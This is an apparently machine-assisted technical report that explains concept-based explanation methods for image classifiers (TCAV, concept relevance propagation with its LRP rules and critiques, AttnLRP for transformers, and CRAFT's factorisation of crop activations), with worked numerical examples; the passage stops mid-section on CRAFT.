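# Explaining an image classifier's decision by several scored concepts: concept relevance propagation, CRAFT and related methods

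## What is a concept-based explanation of a classifier's decision?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a trained image classifier's output in terms of visual features, called concepts, such as fur, a saw blade or wrinkled skin. It lists several concepts, illustrates each with pieces of example images, and scores each by its contribution to the predicted class. Researchers turned to concepts because heatmaps, the more common kind of explanation, mark the important pixels but do not show what the model responded to there. Two of the best-known methods, concept relevance propagation (CRP) and CRAFT, date from 2022. Both explain an existing classifier without changing it.

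### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. Researchers designed most concept methods for convolutional neural networks, which process the picture in a series of layers. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), gives an example with a picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant to get a single number. Sliding the filter over every position where it fits gives a 28 × 28 grid of these numbers, since 32 − 5 + 1 = 28. This grid is called a channel or feature map. Six filters give six channels, and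 the next layer slides its own filters over all six at once.

Each number in a channel is an activation, the output of one unit of the network for that picture. Many networks replace negative values with zero after each layer, so their activations are zero or above. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents a layer's whole output as a cube, with two dimensions for the position in the image and the third for the channel.

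Training sets each filter's weights, and people find out afterwards which pattern the filter responds to. According to Li and colleagues, filters in the first layer often respond to edges at a certain angle or to opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The final layers combine the activations into one raw score per class, called a logit, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities.

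Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have since taken over. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that nearly all methods for finding concepts in parts of an image rely on a unit's position in the layer matching a place in the picture. That match is much looser in a transformer.

### What a heatmap leaves out

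A heatmap gives each pixel or region of an image one number for how much it counted towards the classifier's output. One simple method uses the gradient to compute how fast the logit of the class would change if a pixel changed slightly, and colours each pixel accordingly. Other methods cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes, or pass the output score backwards through the layers.

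Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show how little a heatmap can convey in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced CRP. A network placed one portrait in the age group 3 to 7, another in 25 to 32, and a third in 60 and over. All three heatmaps mark the eye region, so a user who had only the heatmaps could easily conclude that the network had used the same evidence each time.

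The CRP analysis of the same portraits found different features for each face. For the child, the network responded to large irises and round eyes. For the young adult, it responded to the larger visible area of the white of the eye and more noticeable eyebrows. For the oldest face, it responded to heavy wrinkles around the eyes and on the lids, and pronounced tear sacs next to a large, knobby nose. These descriptions are the researchers' own interpretation of example images, and the three portraits are only an illustration. The heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not whether their colour, shape, texture or a combination of these mattered. Achtibat and colleagues found a similar pattern with birds, where heatmaps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the bird.

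Many channels are active at any one position in a layer. As *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains, a heatmap adds up their contributions, which loses the information about how much each channel contributed. A concept-based explanation keeps the contributions separate.

Heatmaps have other weaknesses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, cite work in which networks with random weights produced heatmaps similar to those of the trained network. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) warns of confirmation bias. People favour whatever fits their expectations, so a bright patch on a plausible part of the picture is easy to accept. Concepts do not remove this risk, because a person must still interpret them.

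### Concepts as channels, directions and subspaces

The field has no single definition of a concept. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition under which a concept can be "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object ...". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1 for the degree to which the concept is present. For the methods in this report, a concept is a visual feature that the model represents internally, but the methods differ in which part of a layer they use to represent it.

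The simplest choice of concept is a single channel. If one filter responds to fur wherever fur appears, its channel is the fur concept. CRP usually defines concepts this way, which requires no extra training or labelled data because the channels are already in the network. But Lee and colleagues call single units an overly simple choice, because networks spread information over many units.

A direction can represent a concept that is spread over several channels. Take a layer with 512 channels. At each position in the image, its 512 activations are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a list of 512 weights, one per channel, so a concept can be a mixture, such as much of channel 12, a little of channel 80 and none of the rest. A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A concept can also be represented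 by a subspace, which combines several directions. Achtibat and colleagues treat single channels as concepts in most of their experiments, but accept that several filters may jointly span such a subspace.

Kim and colleagues introduced the concept vector, a direction in activation space that stands for a concept, in a 2018 method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Their standard example is the concept "striped" in a network that recognises zebras. The analyst runs photos of striped objects and random photos through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. Moving the activations a small step along this vector makes them more like those of striped objects, and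 the analyst can check whether the zebra logit rises.

The example pictures need not come from the network's training data, and in some experiments Kim and colleagues used only about 30 from a search engine. To check what a vector had captured, they sorted other images by similarity to it. Among pictures of stripes, pinstripes were most similar to the "CEO" vector, perhaps because of the suits and ties in photos of executives. So a vector can capture whatever its example pictures have in common, intended or not. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts with unstable results. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) later reported that vectors for the same concept may have different effects in different layers, that a vector can mix its concept with others, and that it can depend on where in the image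 the concept appears.

The larger practical limit is that an analyst has to think of a concept and collect pictures of it before testing for it. An analyst who never suspects that trousers matter to the class "shovel" will not test for them.

### Splitting, illustrating and scoring

Later methods extract the concepts from the network itself, without labelled examples. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe the procedure as two steps, extracting the concepts and scoring them. Between these steps, the method must also show what each concept is, because users could not understand the result otherwise.

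To split the decision, the analyst cuts the network at one layer. The part before the cut, $h$, turns the picture $x$ into activations $a = h(x)$, and the part after it, $g$, turns the activations into a class score, so that the whole model is $f(x) = g(h(x))$. Many methods then rewrite the activations as a sum,

$$a \approx u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_k v_k,$$

where each $v_i$ is a concept vector and each $u_i$ a coefficient for how much of that concept the picture contains. CRP skips this fitting step and takes the channels as they are.

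A reader can't interpret the numbers in a concept vector. The method therefore searches a set of images for those in which the concept is strongest, measured by its coefficient or its contribution to the class, and displays a few cropped or masked pieces of them, called example snippets. The user looks for what the snippets have in common and names the concept.

Finally, the method gives each concept a relevance score for the class. One direct way to compute the score is to set the concept's coefficient to zero and record how far the logit falls. Other methods trace the logit backwards through the network or use derivatives. A score's meaning depends on how it was computed, so scores of 0.3 from two methods may not be comparable.

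*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) opens with a photo of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50, a widely used network, classified as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks the regions that influenced the decision but doesn't show why they suggest a shovel. The CRAFT display uses separate colours to mark where two concepts, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants", appear in the photo. Dirt is common in pictures of the class "shovel", which also include people wearing ski pants while clearing snow from a driveway. According to this explanation, the network treated the astronaut's trousers as ski pants. Fel and colleagues add that its training images probably included no spacesuits.

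This explanation points to the training pictures of shovels, which also contain snow clothes and soil, as the source of the error. To test this, a developer can look for other photos with similar trousers and bare ground but no shovel, and see whether the classifier makes the same mistake. Until someone does so, the explanation of the astronaut remains a well-supported guess about a single photo.

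### One prediction or a whole class

The astronaut display is a local explanation, meaning that it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes how the model treats a whole class or dataset. An ordinary heatmap is always local, and Kim and colleagues point out how hard it is to generalise from it. If the ears are brighter in one cat's heatmap than in another's, the user would have to look through many pictures to form an impression of how important ears are for the class "cat". TCAV gives one number for the concept and the class, but that number alone does not explain any single photo.

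A method can connect explanations of a whole class with explanations of a single image by scoring the same concepts in both. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found concepts that appear to be the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The global part of the display ranks these concepts by their influence on the class. The local part shows where each concept appears in one photo, using a separate heatmap for each, called a concept heatmap. A user can see that jeans influence the class as a whole and where they are in this photo.

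A concept's global score, for a whole class, can differ from its local score, for one image, and both can be correct. In the 2023 framework by Fel, Boutin and colleagues, local scores for the class "espresso" fell into several groups. The coffee in the cup mattered most in many pictures, while the foam, the latte art or the handle of the cup mattered most in others. A global ranking averages over such groups, so the top concept for a class may matter little to a particular prediction.

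The main methods followed each other quickly: TCAV in 2018, ACE in 2019, ICE in 2021, then CRP and CRAFT in 2022.

### Models with a built-in concept layer

All five explain a classifier after training, whereas a concept bottleneck model has concepts built in from the start. It first predicts a set of concepts, such as beak shape and wing colour, and then computes the class from these predictions alone. In the standard version, people choose the concepts and label the training images for each one. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that an expert who sees a wrongly predicted concept can correct it and thereby correct the final prediction.

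This control requires training a new model and usually supplying the labels, which is hard to justify when an organisation's existing classifier already works well. A built-in concept also does not always match its name. Lee and colleagues describe "concept leakage", in which a unit labelled "beak" comes to carry other information that raises accuracy.

Explaining an existing classifier avoids retraining, but the concepts are the analyst's description of the computation, and the model isn't constrained to use them. Methods that rebuild the activations from concepts lose some detail. Kůr and colleagues point out that the scores then describe the prediction from the rebuilt activations, which may differ from the original prediction. They prove that the average gap between the two predictions is at most the reconstruction error times a constant, which depends on how sharply the output of the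 rest of the network changes with small changes in its input. CRP has no such gap because it uses the network's own channels, but its scores depend on the rule it uses to divide the output among them.

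## How does concept relevance propagation locate and score concepts?

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) starts from the classifier's logit for one class and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it. CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015 that produces a single heatmap. At a layer the user chooses, CRP passes the score back through only selected channels, so each channel has its own heatmap and relevance score.

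### Sharing out the logit

In most layers, a unit $j$ multiplies each input activation $a_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$ and adds up the products:

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}.$$

The product $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$. An activation function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, then turns $z_j$ into the unit's activation.

LRP goes through these steps in reverse. Suppose that unit $j$ has received an amount of relevance $R_j$ from the layers above it. LRP shares this amount among the unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions:

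$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

An input usually feeds several units, and its relevance is the sum of what it receives from all of them, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. The process begins at the output, where the chosen class's relevance is its logit and every other class's relevance is zero. An activation function has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

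The shares $z_{ij}/z_j$ of any one unit add up to 1. The total therefore stays the same from one layer to the next, a property called conservation:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j \Big( R_j \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \Big) = \sum_j \big( R_j \times 1 \big).$$

If the logit is 4, the relevance scores in each layer, down to the pixels, add up to 4. In real networks the totals differ slightly, because many units also add a constant, and the relevance assigned to that constant is not passed on to the pixels.

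For example, a small network might have three input pixels, a "fur" channel and an "eye" channel of one unit each, and a logit for "dog". The fur channel has activation 2 and weight 1.5, so it contributes 3 to the logit. The eye channel has activation 1 and weight 1, so it contributes 1. The logit is therefore 4, and the fur channel receives relevance 3 and the eye channel receives relevance 1.

Pixel 1 contributed 1.5 of the fur channel's activation of 2, and pixel 2 contributed 0.5. Pixel 1 therefore receives three quarters of the channel's relevance, or 2.25, and pixel 2 receives 0.75. Pixels 2 and 3 each contributed 0.5 to the eye channel, so each receives half of that channel's relevance of 1.

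| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| Eye | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ordinary LRP heatmap | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 4 |

Ordinary LRP gives only the bottom row. Someone who sees 1.25 at pixel 2 cannot tell that it combines fur and eye.

Relevance can also be negative. If the eye channel had a weight of −1, the logit would be 2 and the channels would receive 3 and −1, so the eye would count as evidence against "dog".

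### Letting one channel through

To obtain the fur row of the table, CRP sets the eye channel's relevance to zero on the way back and then continues as before. In simplified notation, the rule from Achtibat and colleagues is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = m_j \cdot \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

The mask $m_j$ equals 1 if unit $j$ belongs to a channel that the user listed for this layer, and 0 otherwise. The equation is the LRP rule with every unlisted channel blocked. A convolutional channel has one unit for each position in the image, and the mask keeps or blocks all of them together.

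The mask affects only the backward pass. CRP does not remove the eye channel from the network, and the prediction stays the same.

A user can combine conditions. If the list for one layer includes the fur and eye channels, relevance can pass through either, and the resulting heatmap is the sum of the two channels' heatmaps. If the user picks one channel in each of two layers, only relevance that flows through both channels reaches the pixels. In layers without a list, all relevance passes through.

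Let $R_i(c)$ be the relevance that unit $i$ receives when the mask lets only concept $c$ through. The concept's relevance score is the sum over all units in the masked layer or any one layer below it:

$$S(c) = \sum_i R_i(c).$$

This gives 3 for fur and 1 for eye. An ordinary LRP pass computes a relevance for every hidden unit, so one pass scores all the channels in a layer. Each concept heatmap needs its own masked pass, which takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

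A concept with a higher score can look dimmer in a heatmap than one with a lower score. In one of the dog pictures that Achtibat and colleagues analysed, the fur channel scored higher than the eye channel. But the fur's relevance was spread over much of the body, while the eye's fell on a few pixels, which looked bright and made the eye seem more important in the ordinary heatmap than it was.

### A full explanation of one bird

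Achtibat and colleagues applied the method to a photo of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker with a spotted front. The classifier was a ResNet34, a 34-layer convolutional network, which they had trained further to distinguish 200 bird species. It correctly classified 76% of the test pictures.

The ordinary heatmap mainly marks the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. It does not show how much these parts contributed to the decision compared with the feathers.

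For the CRP explanation, the researchers ranked the channels of a middle layer of the network by their relevance to the predicted species. For each of the top channels, they then computed a concept heatmap and collected example snippets from pictures in which the channel had been most relevant. After looking at the snippets, they named each channel.

| Channel | Name given by the researchers | Main location in the photo |
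|---|---|---|
| 210 and 130 | dots | torso |
| 10 | red spot | head |
| 187 | black eyes | head |
| 19 | elongated dots and stripes | wings |

The dotted texture was the most relevant feature, although the ordinary heatmap drew attention to the head. Colour seems to have mattered too, since the snippets for channel 10 are all red and those for channel 187 contain only black or brown eyes. The "black eyes" channel is not specific to this species, or even to birds, because pictures of cats and dogs also contain such eyes.

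The same relevance values can show which concept matters most in one part of a picture. For a region $\mathcal{I}$, the regional score adds up the concept's relevance inside that region only:

$$S_{\mathcal{I}}(c) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i(c).$$

In the three-pixel example, if the region is pixels 2 and 3, fur scores 0.75 and eye scores 1. Eye therefore ranks higher in this region, even though fur leads by 3 to 1 in the whole picture.

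A concept atlas shows these regional rankings in a single image. The software divides the photo into superpixels, patches of neighbouring, similar-looking pixels, and computes each concept's score in each patch. It fills each patch with the colour of the highest-scoring concept and adds dots in the colour of the second-highest. To keep the atlas readable, Achtibat and colleagues can leave out patches whose average relevance per pixel is below a tenth of the highest.

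In the flicker's atlas, "red spot" and "black eyes" are the most relevant concepts at the head, and the two "dots" channels are the most relevant across most of the upper body. "Red spot" also ranks second in part of the tail, where the network detected a strip of red that is easy to miss in the ordinary heatmap.

A user can also pick a region of an image and find the concepts most relevant there. In a photo of a stork, the three most relevant channels at the beak all responded to red or orange. At the wing, the most relevant channels responded to textures, which the researchers named "parallel lines", "finely lined" and "wooly".

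Another atlas shows which concepts contributed when a network labelled a photo of a man standing in water "swimming trunk". The five most relevant channels in the layer concerned his upper body, skin and hair, and the water. None seemed to concern the trunks directly, which Achtibat and colleagues take as a sign that the network is unreliable here. But five channels from one layer are a small sample, and a channel for the trunks could have ranked just below them. Editing the trunks out of the photo would test more directly whether the network relied on them.

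### Breaking a concept into lower-layer concepts

A high-level channel takes its input from channels in the layer below, so CRP can also show what a concept is made of. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with channel 102, which they named "animal on branch", in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another widely used network. Their example photo shows a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird.

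They blocked every other channel in the layer and passed the relevance of channel 102 down by one layer. They then added up what each lower channel received over all positions in the image:

$$S_{j \to i} = \sum_{b \in j} \, \sum_{a \in i} R_{a \leftarrow b}.$$

In this formula, $j$ is the upper channel and $i$ the lower one, while $b$ and $a$ run over their respective units, one for each position in the image. The researchers kept the two lower channels with the highest totals and repeated the step for the next layer down. This produces a graph in which the width of each line shows how much of the relevance flows along it.

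Some of the lower-layer channels in the graph concern the branch, with names such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby". Others concern the plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". These fit the name "animal on branch", but they also suggest that the channel can activate without an animal. Feathers, fur or threads combined with something horizontal may be enough.

The graph applies to this photo only. In a different photo, the same channel may get most of its relevance from other lower-layer channels. Earlier methods drew such graphs from the network's weights or from average activations, so their graphs described a whole class or the whole model. The graph also leaves out all but the top two channels at each step, and the omitted channels may together hold a large part of the total relevance.

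### What the user has to assume and choose

CRP as described so far treats each channel as one concept. Achtibat and colleagues examined this assumption by looking for channels with similar activations in a version of VGG-16. One group of channels responded to various buttons and keys, so a user might want to merge them into a single "button" concept.

These channels differ in their relevance. In a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons (7 and 94) had positive relevance for the correct class. A channel for keyboard layouts (357) had negative relevance, and a fourth channel (446) had none, although it was active. For a laptop, the keyboard channel had positive relevance and the round-button channels had negative relevance. Channel 446 was most relevant for typewriter keyboards. Merging the four channels would have cancelled out the differences that the network uses to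 separate these classes.

Conversely, one channel can respond to several unrelated things. CRP still gives it one score and one heatmap per picture, and a few snippets may show only one of the things it responds to.

The user must also choose the layer. Achtibat and colleagues chose layers fairly freely for their illustrations, but they recommend starting with the higher ones, where concepts tend to be more abstract and more specific to a class. Different layers give different lists of concepts for the same prediction, and no single list is the correct one.

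The choice of propagation rule is less visible, but it directly affects the numbers. The basic rule divides by $z_j$, which causes trouble when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, then $z_j$ is 0.1, and a unit with relevance 1 passes on 30 and −29. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent such extremes:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j.$$

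In deep networks this rule still tends to give noisy heatmaps, so Achtibat and colleagues used it only in the dense layers, where every unit receives input from all units of the layer before. For most convolutional layers they used the $z^+$-rule, which ignores negative contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, z_{kj})} R_j.$$

The flat rule was applied in the first convolutional layer. It gives every input an equal share of a unit's relevance, whatever the input's weight. If a unit has relevance 2 and two inputs, which contribute 3 and −1, each input receives 1.

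| Rule | Used in | First input receives | Second input receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (with a very small ε) | dense layers | 3 | −1 |
| $z^+$ | most convolutional layers | 2 | 0 |
| flat | first convolutional layer | 1 | 1 |

All three rules conserve the total of 2, so conservation alone does not determine the scores. This problem does not appear in the fur-and-eye example because all its contributions are positive, so the ε-rule and the $z^+$-rule agree.

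LRP can give different results for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Achtibat and colleagues therefore convert a network to an equivalent standard form before explaining it. For example, they merge batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, into the neighbouring layer.

### Do the heatmaps depend on the later layers?

Before CRP was published, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) raised a serious objection to the $z^+$-rule in *When Explanations Lie*. They argue that many methods with modified backward rules produce heatmaps that hardly depend on the network's later layers. Those layers decide between the classes, so such a heatmap could not explain the decision.

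For a given picture, the $z^+$-rule turns each backward step into multiplication by a matrix of shares, none of them negative. The heatmap is the product of all these matrices, applied to the relevance at the output. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $C = c\,\gamma^{T}$. For any vector $v$ of relevance from above,

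$$C v = c\,(\gamma^{T} v) = \lambda c,$$

where $\lambda$ is a single number. The pattern $c$ is the same whatever $v$ was. Only the overall strength or the sign can change, and software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them.

A small calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below and one quarter to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left unit's share is 0.75 after one layer and about 0.52 after five. If it all starts on the right, the left unit's share after five layers is about 0.48, so the two cases are almost indistinguishable.

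Negative shares can prevent this convergence. Sixt and colleagues exempt the basic LRP rule because in common networks it gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient.

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and also on a small network. They first compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a random class. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, the affected methods scored close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. With the $z^+$-rule, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same picture were almost the same. In a second test, they replaced the weights of the later layers with random numbers, and the affected heatmaps again changed very little.

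They also tested a mixture of rules close to CRP's, with the basic rule in the dense layers and the $z^+$-rule or a related rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, the heatmaps now changed when the weights did, but mostly because whole regions became stronger or weaker, while the details within each region stayed much the same. In ResNet-50, the mixture did not solve the problem.

Sixt and colleagues did not test CRP, but their argument has different consequences for its scores and its heatmaps. A channel's score depends on the rules in the layers above it. The button channels are in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, where the only layers above them are dense layers that use the ε-rule. Their relevance changed sign between "laptop" and "remote control". The flicker's channels are in the middle of ResNet34, with many $z^+$ layers above them, so their ranking could depend less on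 the class than it appears to. A user can check this by ranking the channels for a second class on the same photo.

The concept heatmaps also depend on the layers below the mask. The relevance starts at the positions where the channel mattered, so the heatmap should still mark roughly the right area, but its fine detail may have little to do with that channel.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped develop LRP, respond to the test with random weights in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They point out that LRP does poorly on this test but clearly beats several gradient methods on tests that cover up parts of the image.

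They give two reasons for the mismatch. The first is that noisy heatmaps score well on the test. Two maps of random dots have almost nothing in common, so a method that produced only random dots would get an excellent score. Gradient methods do well partly because their heatmaps are noisy.

The other reason is that a network keeps much of its old behaviour when its upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNets, shortcut connections also copy activations past each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised the weights of a single layer in a ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

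These arguments show that the random-weights test is a poor way to rank methods, but the mathematical result is still valid. The arguments also do not explain why the cat and spaniel heatmaps look alike, because only the class changes in that comparison and all the weights stay intact.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), a later attempt to explain the puzzle, suggests that the heatmaps represent the input information the network used and do not score the inputs. If so, a CRP heatmap would be better read as a picture of the evidence than as a set of numbers to add up. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still lists failure on such tests as a risk of modified backward rules.

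### Relevance rules for transformers

CRP's equations assume that each layer multiplies activations by fixed weights. Transformers break this assumption. A transformer splits a picture into patches, or a text into pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers. In a step called attention, it computes how much each piece should take from every other piece and mixes their contents accordingly:

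$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are all computed from the current input, and $d_k$ is a fixed size. Softmax turns raw scores into positive proportions that add up to 1. In the product $AV$, both factors are activations, and the basic LRP rule does not specify how to divide relevance between them.

An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the proportions in $A$ as constants and sends all the relevance through $V$. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, developed rules that also cover $A$. Each product of an entry of $A$ and an entry of $V$ receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, and the two factors get half each. For the softmax, their rule is

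$$R_i^{l-1} = x_i \Big( R_i^{l} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{l} \Big),$$

where $x_i$ is a raw score, $s_i$ is the resulting proportion, and $R^{l}$ and $R^{l-1}$ are the relevance before and after this backward step. If all $N$ raw scores are zero, the softmax still outputs $1/N$ for each. The rule then gives the raw scores no relevance and assigns it to a hidden constant. Most earlier variants forced all the relevance onto the inputs, which could make the numbers unstable.

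The AttnLRP rules did better than earlier methods in faithfulness tests on several language models and on vision transformers. Results were noisier on vision transformers, so Achtibat and colleagues added a noise-reducing rule for those models' linear layers.

The AttnLRP rules also assign a relevance to each hidden neuron, so a user can treat neurons as concepts, much as CRP treats channels. In one example, a language model gave "Arctic" as the completion of a sentence about where polar bears live. The researchers found a relevant neuron that responded to texts about cold and winter. They changed the answer to "Desert" by switching that neuron off and activating one for dry climates.

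A weakness of the halving rule is that its scores depend on the order in which the network multiplies its inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the rule gives 12 to the bracket and 12 to the 4, then splits the bracket's share equally, so the scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The most relevant input is different, although the function and the output are the same. A removal test would rate the three numbers equally, because setting any of them to zero lowers the result by 24.

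You et al. also compared the two sets of rules on BERT, a language model, using film reviews as input. Relevance scores from the simpler CP-LRP more closely matched the effect of removing single words, especially when they applied it in the middle and later layers. But AttnLRP had done better in tests that remove or insert many words in order of relevance. The best rules therefore depend on the test, and a transformer's concept scores should be reported with the rules used to compute them.

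Researchers have repeatedly found parts of the transformer that the rules did not cover. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations did not pass relevance through the blocks between the attention steps. *Revisiting LRP* reports that existing versions also ignored positional encoding, the numbers that mark each piece's position in the input, and so violated conservation.

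Other work makes the method easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which does not depend on a particular architecture because it follows the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules to score parts of the input to models that handle both images and text.

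Graphs like the one for "animal on branch" take a lot of computation to build for large language models. One backward pass gives the relevance of every hidden state, but finding how much relevance flowed from one state to another takes a separate calculation for each state in the upper layer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) speeds this up by running many of these calculations together and dropping states with little relevance.

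For convolutional networks, Achtibat and colleagues published their CRP code as zennit-crp, an open-source package based on PyTorch. Their published experiments used version 0.6, from 2023. Another package, LXT, applies the AttnLRP rules to language models and vision transformers, and its developers describe it as under active development. According to LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, so a company would have to arrange a licence before using it.

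## How does CRAFT find concepts and score them?

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability) treats a concept as a direction in activation space, so one concept can combine many channels. It finds these directions for a class by factorising the activations of many image crops, which gives a small set of concept vectors. It then scores each concept by how strongly random changes in the amount of that concept affect the class's logit.

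### From pictures to a table of activations

The analyst chooses a class and collects pictures that the model assigns to it, whatever their true labels. Fel and colleagues use the model's predictions because they want to understand the model rather than the people who labelled the data. A photo of a rake that the model classifies as a shovel therefore belongs in the "shovel" set, where it may help reveal what misled the model.

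The software then takes random crops from the pictures and resizes them to the network's input size. A crop often shows only part of the scene, such as an ear or some grass, which makes it easier to separate the concepts. The earlier method ACE cut out irregular segments and filled the area around them with a fixed value, which can affect the activations. Plain crops avoid this problem, and most modern networks were trained on similar random crops.

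CRAFT runs each crop through the first part of the network, $h$, up to the chosen layer. In a convolutional network, it then averages each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. Grass therefore gives similar numbers whether it is at the top or the bottom of the crop. Each crop's numbers form one row of a table $A$, with one column per channel.

In the university exercise *Lab 5 Concept-based Explainable AI*, Poeta (2024) ran CRAFT with ResNet50 on 300 pictures of rabbits. Each picture was cut into nine crops of 80 by 80 pixels, for a total of 2,700. The chosen layer has 2,048 channels, so $A$ contained about 5.5 million numbers.

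### Factorising the table

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates $A$ by the product of two much smaller tables:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \, \lVert A - U W^{T} \rVert_F^2.$$

The expression $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries, so the procedure makes the total squared error as small as it can. Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, with one weight per channel. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Neither $U$ nor $W$ may have negative entries.

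In the rabbit example, Poeta asked for 10 concepts. $U$ then had 2,700 × 10 entries and $W$ had 2,048 × 10, together less than 1% of the number in $A$. With so few concepts, each has to account for a pattern that many crops share.

A case with three crops and three channels can be solved by hand. Suppose the first crop shows a saw blade and has activations (2, 1, 0), the second shows a tree trunk and has (0, 1, 2), and the third shows both and has (2, 2, 2). Two concepts reproduce the table exactly:

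$$
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The rows of the last table are the concept vectors for "blade" and "trunk". The table before it is $U$, and its bottom row shows that the third crop contains one unit of each concept. The middle channel is active in all three crops, so it could not serve as a concept for either object. The factorisation divides its activity between the two concepts.

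Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorisation that allows negative numbers, also reproduces the table exactly, but with vectors in the directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The blade crop is then the sum of the two vectors, the trunk crop is the first minus the second, and the combined crop is twice the first. The second vector means something like "blade rather than trunk", which no snippet could illustrate on its own. NMF bans negative numbers, so its concepts can only add to each other. Fel and colleagues note that this constraint also tends to produce many zeros in both tables. Each crop then contains few concepts, and each concept uses few channels.

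Finding the best factorisation is intractable for large tables, so the software holds $W$ fixed and finds the best $U$, then holds $U$ fixed and finds the best $W$, and repeats these steps until the error stops falling. Each step is easy to solve, but the final factorisation may not be the best possible one, or the only good one.

### Describing a new picture

Once the analyst has the concept vectors, CRAFT can express any other picture in terms of them. It computes the picture's activations $a = h(x)$, keeps $W$ fixed, and looks for the non-negative amounts that come closest to reproducing $a$:

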